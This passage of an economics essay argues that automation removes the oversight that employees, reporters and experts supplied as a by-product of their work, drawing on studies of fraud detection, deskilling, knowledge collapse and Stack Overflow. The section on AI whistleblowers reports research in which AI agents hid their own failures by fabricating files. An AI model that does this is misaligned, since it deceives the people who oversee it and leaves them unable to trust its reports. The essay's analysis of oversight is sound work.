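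Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy and cannot fall below zero, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate p falls. Cleverer payment rules might slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed still has no upper limit as p approaches zero. There is some evidence that effort does fall in this way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

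Bastani and Cachon's result could lead managers to delay adopting better AI, to choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive, or to drop human review and accept occasional failures. Yin and colleagues propose an alternative in which the employer plants errors in a small fraction of documents and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If one document in twenty contains a planted error and the bonus is $20, the reviewer earns an expected $1 per document by checking, no matter how rarely the AI itself fails. She cannot tell which errors are planted, so she catches the real ones too.

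Planting errors for reviewers to find works well for routine work whose errors an employer knows how to fake. It helps less with failures that nobody has thought of, and it requires control over the documents the reviewer sees. A bank can plant false refusals among the loan decisions its own staff review, but an outside journalist or residents' group studying the bank cannot.

### What local newspapers were worth to taxpayers

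Nobody has measured the private and social returns to making AI systems legible. Local newspapers allow a comparison, since their reporters made town and county governments legible to people in the area, including many who never bought a copy. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied what happened to the interest American local governments paid on their bonds after a newspaper closed. Lenders should charge a government more if it becomes more wasteful or harder to assess when no reporter is watching it.

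One study covered 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 and had no more than three beforehand. From three years after the closure, yields on newly issued bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. For bonds that depend on a particular project's income, the rise was 10.6 basis points.

A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so Gao and colleagues tested for this in three ways. First, yields rose by 7.3 basis points more in counties where a newspaper closed than in neighbouring counties of similar population that had their own newspaper. Second, closures raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers and had no significant effect in counties with many. The third test used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made a closure about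 ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points. This test is valid only if Craigslist did not affect local government finances in some other way, but together the three tests make a convincing case that the closures caused the increase.

The paper's headline cost of $650,000 per bond issue is less secure. It is an average issue of $65 million multiplied by ten basis points and ten years, but the main estimate is 5.5 basis points, which gives a cost of about $360,000. Part of that compensates lenders for holding bonds that had become harder to value, and is not a sign of waste. Government payrolls and deficits did grow after closures, which suggests that some of the increase in borrowing costs reflects worse management. Newspapers that cut back to fewer than four issues a week are also counted as closures, but excluding them made no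 significant difference to the main results.

The Craigslist test also shows how private and social returns can diverge. The website made newspapers less profitable, but scrutiny of local government remained just as valuable. Classified advertisements had helped pay for that scrutiny, and a newspaper could not collect the hundreds of thousands of dollars it saved taxpayers. The internet did not fill the gap, at least in those years, since closures raised yields by about as much in states with high internet use as in others.

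In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford economist James Hamilton estimated the return on individual news investigations. As an invented example, suppose a newspaper spends $200,000 on a series about failures in a state's probation system, and the state then reforms the system. An economist could estimate how many killings by people on probation the reforms prevent, put a money value on the lives saved, and subtract the cost of the reforms. If the net benefit came to $58 million, society would gain $290 for each dollar the newspaper spent.

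A typical investigation would return less, because the example assumes a series that leads to reforms, and many investigations change nothing. The economist would also have to show that the series caused the reforms and that the reforms prevented the killings. Still, if only one investigation in a hundred did this much good and the other 99 cost the same and achieved nothing, society would get back almost $3 for every dollar spent. The newspaper could not charge the people whose lives the reforms saved, because they would not know they had been saved.

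## Oversight as a by-product of human work

Classified advertisements paid for newspapers' scrutiny of local government, although advertisers were not trying to buy it. Wages have paid for oversight in much the same way. A bank hires a loan officer to decide on loans, but over a year she also notices that one branch's income figures look wrong, learns which rules her colleagues ignore, and complains about this to a friend at another bank. She may refuse an instruction she thinks is illegal, and if the matter is serious she may go to a regulator or a journalist. Her contract mentions almost none of this, and the bank might prefer she did less of it.

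The argument's third premise is that society got much of its oversight from people like her, and that automation removes that oversight along with their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues make this claim about whole economies and states, but the evidence comes mostly from companies and hospitals.

### Joint production

Economists speak of joint production when one activity yields two products, as sheep yield wool and mutton. If a cheap synthetic fibre replaces wool, farmers keep fewer sheep and mutton becomes scarce, even though people like it as much as before. The price of mutton then rises, which makes it worthwhile for some farmers to keep sheep for the meat alone. Outsiders pay nothing for the oversight that a loan officer supplies, so when it becomes scarce, no rising price encourages anyone to supply more.

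Suppose the loan officer costs the bank 100 a year, and her noticing and reporting is worth 30 a year to people outside the bank. An AI system makes equally good lending decisions for 90. The bank switches and saves 10, other people lose 30, and society is 20 worse off (assuming she finds equally valuable work elsewhere). If the AI system costs 40, the bank saves 60 and society is 30 better off despite losing the oversight.

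Automation can therefore be worthwhile overall and still leave too little oversight. If an inspector who cost 15 a year could notice what the loan officer used to notice, society would gain another 15 by hiring one. The bank has no reason to pay for the inspector, since the benefit goes to outsiders.

The example assumes the oversight that employees supply is worth a lot, and that the AI system produces no such by-product itself. The first assumption is easier to test than the second, which is doubtful because AI systems can leave detailed logs.

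### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, and identified who first brought each one to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) revised the paper with a slightly smaller sample and got somewhat different results.

| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 working paper | 2009 revision |
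|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% | 7% |

The revision covers 216 cases, and its percentages are based on the 152 that did not come to light through the company's own management or board. Employees account for the largest share in both versions, but no group dominates. Dyck and colleagues likewise concluded in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010 that detection "takes a village".

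Dyck and colleagues' explanation is close to joint production. Employees, industry regulators and financial analysts "gather a lot of relevant information as a by-product of their normal work". At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee discovered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a much stronger financial motive to find fraud, but they must search for it from outside. In the revised paper's statistical model, access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. This advantage disappeared when frauds with larger penalties were given more weight, perhaps because a very large fraud gives outsiders enough reason to investigate.

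Employees may learn about a fraud in the course of their ordinary work, but reporting it can badly damage their careers. Among whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Financial rewards encourage reporting. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, which matters most in industries such as healthcare, where the government is a large customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. This suggests that many employees in other industries know about frauds and keep quiet. Knowledge of a fraud is therefore a by-product of work, but reporting it is a contribution to a public good, which people undersupply because they bear the risk themselves while most of the benefit goes to others.

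These figures cover only frauds that led to a lawsuit, usually with a settlement of at least $3 million. They leave out frauds that nobody noticed and those that a colleague stopped early. They may also understate the role of employees, because the media get the credit when an employee secretly tips off a journalist. But employees also commit and conceal frauds, so automation removes accomplices as well as witnesses.

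Paid oversight can evidently expand when a legislature demands it, which is harder to reconcile with the premise. In 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which increased the SEC's budget and gave auditors more duties and more independence from management. According to the 2007 paper, people with an official mandate exposed 35% of frauds before the Act and slightly more than half afterwards. In the revision, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%, while the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%.

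However, the definition of a mandate is broad. According to NBER's 2007 summary of the working paper, it includes industry regulators, whose job is not to look for financial fraud, and auditors, who had to disclose any fraud they found but did not have to search for it. Some of their discoveries were therefore also by-products of other work. The period after the Act was also short and unusually full of scandal, so the change may not have lasted.

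*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The association's members investigated the cases and reported on them. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered nearly a quarter of the cases. The sample is not random, but tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

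The employer is the victim in ACFE's cases, whereas in many of the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the company's own managers were misleading investors. An employer gains from hearing about theft, so it has good reason to set up a hotline, but much less reason to make it easy for staff to report the managers to outsiders.

### Skills that fade without practice

A firm may automate the work but keep a few people to supervise it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that such people gradually become worse at supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation decline, so that the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

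Colonoscopy is a good test, because doctors sometimes work with AI and sometimes without it. The doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

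The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the result held after adjusting for age and sex. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have concentrated less on days when the tool was off, which would still be a problem for patients but would be easier to fix than a loss of skill.

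*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

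| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). The Polish estimate, 31% lower, is outside that range. The Norwegian trial makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it does not refute the Polish result, because it also lacked a comparison group and used a different AI tool and measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, likewise treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing.

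### Where the next experts come from

People who already have a skill may keep it for years. A more serious worry is that others will never acquire it. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop: firms automate the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, and some years later there are too few experts to check what the machines do. Their model describes how the stock of human experience, S, changes over time:

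change in S = δ × E^γ × (P + σQ)^(1−γ) − d × S

E is time spent on education, P is practice on the job, and Q is practice in simulations, whose realism σ runs from 0 to 1. The exponent γ measures how much education matters relative to practice, δ sets the overall rate of learning, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Education and practice are multiplied together, so education without any practice produces no experience.

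Suppose that δ is 1, γ is one half, and people spend 4 hours a week on education and 9 on practice. They gain √(4 × 9) = 6 units of experience a year. If a tenth of the stock of experience disappears each year, it settles at 60, where gains and losses balance. If automation then cuts practice to 1 hour, the yearly gain falls to 2. After one year the stock is still 56, and few people would notice anything wrong, but it declines to about 34 after ten years and eventually to 20. In the model, the cost of checking a task is inversely proportional to experience, so at a given wage that cost would eventually triple.

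Simulation could prevent the decline. If it were half as realistic as real work, 16 hours a week would make up for the 8 lost hours of practice. Catalini and colleagues think AI could make simulated practice better than traditional apprenticeship. But employers used to get useful work out of people while they learned, whereas simulation produces nothing to sell, so somebody would have to pay for those hours.

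Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that the loop has begun to break. That research documents falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the model, but it concerns only the first step. It does not show that the juniors firms still hire are learning less, or that experts will be scarce in ten years.

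Some evidence even suggests that AI can help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. The sample is very small. More importantly, these trainees still carried out the examinations themselves, whereas the Missing Junior Loop concerns jobs in which the AI system does the task and the firm no longer hires a trainee.

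Junior jobs are a case of joint production too. A bank hires juniors to do routine work, and some of them may later serve society as regulators, auditors or financial journalists. *The oversight paradox*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, observes that the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. A bank that stops hiring juniors saves their wages but bears only part of the harm from the resulting shortage of experienced people.

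The experts who remain may also speed up their own replacement, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, her correction can become training data that eventually lets the AI system handle such contracts without her. Lawyers might be better off if they all withheld their corrections, but a single lawyer who refuses the work loses her fee, and the company buys the corrections from someone else. This is another free-rider problem, in which no lawyer protects the scarcity that benefits them all. The effect on oversight is less clear, because records of expert corrections could also teach juniors or help a regulator recognise bad contracts, if the companies that own the records share them.

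### When oversight is the whole job

If employees no longer notice errors in passing, a firm can pay people specifically to supervise its AI. Mitchell and colleagues hold that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they doubt that paid supervision works well with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own.

An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for approval. The person in charge starts approving requests without much thought and relies on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since she no longer does the work herself, she also loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes. If the developer then trains the next version on her approvals as a sign of success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that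 are right.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Overseers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take turns at the task, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and bar anyone who profits from an output from approving it. Most of these remedies take time away from production, and some involve close surveillance of staff. A firm will pay for them only as far as its own losses from bad oversight justify the expense.

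One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but their evidence that heavy AI use dulls judgement includes self-reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They partly accept a second objection, that better logs and explanations will help, but reply that an explanation can be wrong and that a reader needs skill to notice.

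### Monitors, logs and AI whistleblowers

Employees were never very good monitors, because they forget things, protect their friends and fear for their jobs. In ACFE's cases, frauds detected through tips had typically lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for those detected by automated monitoring of transactions and data. Automated monitoring accounted for no more than 5% of detections, though fewer than half of the organisations had proactive data monitoring.

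Medicine is a stronger example of better checking with less human work. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support. However, radiologists in a screening programme know what they are looking for, and a biopsy can confirm the result, whereas a loan officer who senses that something is wrong at her branch may be the first person to think of the problem.

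Having many employees also creates many separate chances for someone to notice wrongdoing. Suppose a branch has 20 staff, each with an independent 10% chance of spotting and reporting a fraud. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 88%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, each with the same 10% chance but all sharing the same blind spots, the combined chance may still be only 10%. A model that caught 95% of frauds would do better than the 20 people, but it would probably miss the same kinds of fraud at every branch.

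AI agents could also report wrongdoing themselves. An agent has no career to lose, which removes the main reason employees keep quiet. But the company that runs the agent decides what it can see and whom it can contact. A loan officer can meet a journalist after work even if her managers forbid it, but an agent with no outside channel cannot reach anyone outside the company. Its reports may also be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their own failures, for instance by fabricating files. Even honest agents would raise false alarms. If they handled 10 million transactions a year and wrongly reported one in 10,000, someone would have to investigate 1,000 baseless reports.

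A legislature could require companies to keep logs, open them to inspectors and give AI agents a way to contact a regulator. This might provide better oversight than employees used to, but it would need a budget, whereas employees noticed problems in the course of their work at no extra cost.

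## A model of how AI advice reduces shared knowledge

A loan officer who works out why an application looks odd learns something about that borrower and a little about how loan applications go wrong in general. The general lesson can reach other banks when she discusses it on a trade forum or trains a colleague who later changes jobs. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens to these general lessons when AI gives people good advice about individual cases.

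The model is about knowledge in general, and the paper's examples come from medicine, investment and programming. The paper does not discuss oversight, so applying the model to it is an inference. That inference is reasonable to the extent that people need to know how lending or welfare systems usually fail before they can recognise a failure in a particular case.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

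In each period of the model, everyone makes two predictions. One is about something common to all of them, such as how a disease works, and requires general knowledge. The other is about their own situation, such as what is wrong with a particular patient, and requires context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone but goes out of date as the world changes.

The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge, so this is another case of joint production. A doctor who thinks through a patient's case also adds very slightly to what all doctors know, but she ignores that addition when she decides how hard to think.

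AI supplies only the context-specific knowledge, so it reduces the reward for effort. A doctor who already has an accurate diagnosis gains little by working one out herself. General knowledge increases the reward, because a doctor who understands diseases can do more with what she learns about a patient.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a prediction's error. A prediction counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth, which happens 68% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 4. People increase their effort until a little more would cost them as much as it brings them:

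e^(α−1) = ΔX × G(X) × λI × g(σ⁻² + λI × e + τ)

Their effort then determines how much general knowledge the next period inherits:

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + N × λG × e))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Effort each person makes | Follows from the rest |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (effort e costs e^α / α) | 2 |
| ΔX | Extra value of getting both predictions right (a single symbol, not a change in X) | 1 |
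| X | Stock of general knowledge | 1.64 at the start |
| G | Chance that a prediction of a given precision is right | G(X) = 0.8 at the start |
| g | How fast that chance rises with more precision | Follows from the rest |
| λI | Context-specific precision gained per unit of effort | 1 |
| σ⁻² | Context-specific precision a person has without effort or advice | 1 |
| τ | Precision of the AI's advice | 0, then 3 |
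| N × λG | Number of people who pool their knowledge, times what a unit of effort adds to it | 2 |
| Σ² | How much the world changes between periods | 0.102 |

Without AI, the first equation gives an effort e of about 0.165. A person's context-specific precision is then 1.165, and more precision would raise her chance of being right at a rate of 0.206. Multiplying this rate by 0.8, the chance that her general prediction is right, gives 0.165. When α is 2, the marginal cost of effort is e, so both sides of the equation are about 0.165.

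When AI gives her advice with a precision of 3, her context-specific precision rises to about 4.02. At that level, more precision is worth so little to her that she cuts her effort to 0.021, and her contribution to general knowledge falls by 87%. But her chance of a correct context-specific prediction rises from 72% to 96%, so she has good reason to be pleased with the AI.

The loss appears later, as the world changes and people add too little new knowledge to keep up. With the values in the table, general knowledge is steady before AI arrives. Iterating the two equations gives the following results.

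| | No AI | AI precision 3, at first | AI precision 3, long run | AI precision 1, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.165 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| General prediction right | 80% | 80% | 53% | 71% |
| Context-specific prediction right | 72% | 96% | 95% | 85% |
| Both right | 58% | 76% | 50% | 60% |

After about fifteen periods with the more precise AI, people are worse off than they were without it, even allowing for the effort they save. Each person responds sensibly to the knowledge that earlier people left, but leaves slightly less for the next.

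### When knowledge disappears altogether

In this example, general knowledge declines and then settles. Whether it can instead vanish depends on α, because α affects how people behave when there is very little general knowledge.

When X is small, G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X. The effort equation then makes e^(α−1) proportional to X^(1/2), so effort is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If nobody learned, the second equation would reduce X to X / (1 + Σ²X), which for small X is about X − Σ²X², so the loss in each period is proportional to X². Knowledge recovers if effort shrinks more slowly than X², which requires 1/(2(α−1)) to be less than 2, or α − 1 to be more than 1/4.

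Suppose X falls to a hundredth of an already small value. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to one ten-thousandth of what it was. If α is 2, people's actual effort falls only to a tenth. This is more than enough to maintain X, so knowledge grows again. If α is 1.2, their effort falls to one hundred-thousandth, which is too little. Knowledge then shrinks more, which discourages effort further.

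When α is below 1.25, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. A tipping point separates them. If a community's general knowledge starts above that point, it rises to the high level; otherwise it falls to zero. More precise AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. If AI becomes more precise than that, zero is the only stable outcome, and even a well-informed community ends up there. A small improvement in AI can therefore cause a very large loss of knowledge, although the loss takes many periods.

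The trap exists only if effort responds strongly to its reward. When the reward falls by 1%, people cut their effort by about 1/(α−1)%, and this elasticity must exceed 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on the elasticity and that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure it. It probably differs between fields, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect. The evidence for a trap is therefore much weaker than the argument for a gradual decline, which requires only that people make less effort when they have good advice.

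### Less accurate advice or better pooling

Making AI advice more precise helps people directly, but by less as the advice approaches perfection. It also harms them indirectly, and by more as general knowledge becomes scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on σ⁻², that long-run welfare rises with AI precision up to some level, which can be zero, and falls after that. In the example, people eventually end up better off with an AI of precision 1 than with no AI, but worse off with an AI of precision 3.

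The model therefore includes a regulator who adds random noise to AI advice. If general knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, the regulator first blocks all advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then allows advice up to the best level of precision. This works only if knowledge would recover without AI. The model also ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to the people who live through the ban.

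Kallel and El Louadi object that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that a worldwide limit on accuracy would be very hard to define or enforce. The limit would also hinder oversight by weakening the AI tools that regulators use to find faults, unless the law exempted those tools.

Better pooling, by contrast, raises welfare in every version of the basic model. When more people share what they learn, each person's effort adds more to general knowledge, and the larger stock encourages more effort. But the gain diminishes. In very large communities, the AI precision at which collapse becomes inevitable grows only with the logarithm of N. With α at 1.2, pooling the knowledge of ten times as many people raises that limit by only about 0.9.

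AI might improve pooling by passing on to each user what thousands of others have learned. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension and find that the effect would have to be powerful to sustain general knowledge. With α at 2, pooling would have to grow by about 65% for each additional unit of AI precision, or general knowledge would still fall towards zero as AI became ever more precise. The design of the pooling also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

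In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer wants public institutions, such as universities and public agencies, to run shared records whose claims anyone can audit and contest. Fetzer argues that markets pay well for predictions about a particular person but badly for validation and replication. The shared records would themselves be a public good that needs funding, because the institutions would have to pay people to check the claims.

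### Advice without understanding, and people who learn anyway

The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless by itself. This is plausible for a doctor who must interpret a test result. But a patient who takes the right pill gets better whether or not she knows how it works, and a bank can profit from a good lending recommendation that nobody there understands. If advice had even a little value without general knowledge, people would make some effort to improve on it, and that effort would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero. Complete collapse would no longer occur in the model, although more precise advice could still reduce the stock.

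The assumption is more realistic for oversight. A bank needs a correct decision on each loan, while someone judging the bank's system needs to know what a fair decision would have been and what usually makes such systems unfair. An inspector without this knowledge would get little use from a list of 10,000 individually sensible decisions.

The basic model also keeps the precision of AI advice fixed, however little people know. But AI learns from what people write, so its advice might get worse as people's knowledge declines. The model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) focuses on a related danger, that of AI systems training on text written by other AI systems.

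Another objection is that the people in the model are all identical and live for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people most likely to preserve knowledge. Anthropologists have suggested that humans evolved to live long past childbearing age because grandmothers helped to feed and raise the young. Older specialists play a similar role when they teach apprentices or maintain professional standards. They do not do this to solve their own problems, so better AI advice gives them no reason to stop. In the model, a steady contribution from such people would prevent general knowledge from reaching zero.

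Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the floor can be very low, so general knowledge can still fall a long way. Older specialists also started as beginners, so if firms stop hiring juniors, as Catalini and colleagues fear, fewer people will be able to fill the specialists' role in thirty years. Compulsory training would help. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) notes that in professions that require training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

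### Proofs that few people understand

Of the model's assumptions, the one that AI adds no general knowledge has held up worst. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and whose predictions can be used by biologists everywhere. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward, as Gans (2026) recounted in *The Mathematicians are struggling*.

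Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero. More precise advice still lowers it, but AI's own contribution can offset the loss. In the worked example, people added 0.33 per period before they had AI and 0.04 afterwards, so an AI system that added 0.29 would keep general knowledge where it was, and people would keep their 76% chance of getting both predictions right.

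Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create new knowledge mainly where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or costly, they warn that AI may only recycle what it has already produced. Checking whether a welfare system treats people fairly is slow and costly.

Even a correct result adds to X only if people can use it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, 11 September 2026) argues that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify over years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that this process will break down if AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them.

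Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, replied in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that many mathematicians, himself included, care more about solving problems than about understanding, which they value as a means to that end. Yet he agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. A child who asked an AI system for the proof would get it without discovering that pattern.

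Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defended machine proofs in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can master. In his view, formally verified AI proofs would simply add to the results mathematicians can build on.

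Nguyen's argument works well when people agree on what they want to prove. Suppose AI produces a checked proof that a bank's lending system never uses a borrower's race. A regulator can rely on this without following the proof. But somebody has to know that a postcode can reveal race almost as well as a direct record of it, so the proof does not rule out racial discrimination. AI might explain this problem clearly, but people would still need enough general knowledge to judge the explanation and decide what counts as fair. Oversight can therefore draw on knowledge that only AI systems have, but cannot rely on it entirely.

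### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people contribute less when they have AI comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kallel and El Louadi explain that the fall is relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, which makes it stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

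The decline since then has been extreme. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

AI cannot explain the whole decline in Stack Overflow questions, because the monthly count had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT existed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) also attributes the decline to strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users had their questions closed or downvoted.

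A fall in the number of questions need not mean less new knowledge if the missing questions had already been answered. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li report evidence for this from 9.3 million questions asked between 2018 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By September 2026, however, the site's monthly total for all questions was smaller than that increase, so most of the novel questions must have disappeared too.

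The experienced volunteers on whom Robbins's argument relies also seem to be leaving. Huxiu reports that contributors with high reputations are quitting faster, partly because AI-generated answers make these contributors' expertise harder to recognise.

The evidence for Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by two of them, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In August 2026, Huxiu described Wikipedia's genuine traffic as being in structural decline. Only the decline in writing directly reduces what the encyclopaedia contains.

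Stack Overflow's management replied in October 2026 that its critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its loss, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The old answers are still online, but they grow less useful as software changes. Kallel and El Louadi raise the stronger possibility that programmers reason as much as ever but have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count their contributions. In that case AI companies may now hold a better record of what goes wrong in software than Stack Overflow ever did, but they decide who sees their logs, whereas the public could read and correct Stack Overflow.

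## Why citizens have little reason to understand AI-run institutions

A programmer who reads Stack Overflow usually has a bug to fix, so her reading helps her directly. A citizen who spends an evening finding out how banks' AI systems treat borrowers gets much less from it, because she cannot change those systems herself and can only vote for a legislator who might. Premise 4, that citizens will not replace the oversight that automation removes, therefore depends on what that vote is worth.

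### What a vote is worth

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treated political information like any other purchase. It is worth acquiring as long as it brings in more than it costs, and the main cost is time. His argument amounts to saying that a voter should study only if

p × q × B > c

Here p is the chance that her one vote decides the election, B is how much better off she would be under the better government, q is how much studying raises her chance of voting for it, and c is what she gives up to study.

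If p is 1 in 10 million and B is $10,000, then perfect information, which turns a certain mistake into a certain success (q = 1), is worth a tenth of a cent. An evening's reading that makes a citizen 5 percentage points likelier to choose well is worth one-twentieth as much. Staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than it is worth is called rational ignorance.

Downs thought that people pick up some knowledge of politics without effort, from conversation or the radio, and that some enjoy following it. Others learn because they want to lobby, which makes ignorance very uneven. Suppose a weak audit rule costs 200 million people 10 cents each and saves AI companies $20 million. The companies can pay lobbyists to work on the rule all year, while hardly any voter will look it up. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that most theories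 of why special interests win are based on this pattern.

Downs also saw that an informed electorate is a public good. If most citizens understood their interests, the government would have to serve them, and people who had learned nothing would benefit just as much. Citizens solve this problem for national defence by agreeing to taxes that everyone must pay. Downs thought that no government could similarly compel citizens to become informed, because knowledge is hard to measure, people disagree about what a citizen ought to know, and the intrusion would do more harm than good. Democracies had done little more than make civics lessons compulsory.

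### Voters who care about other people

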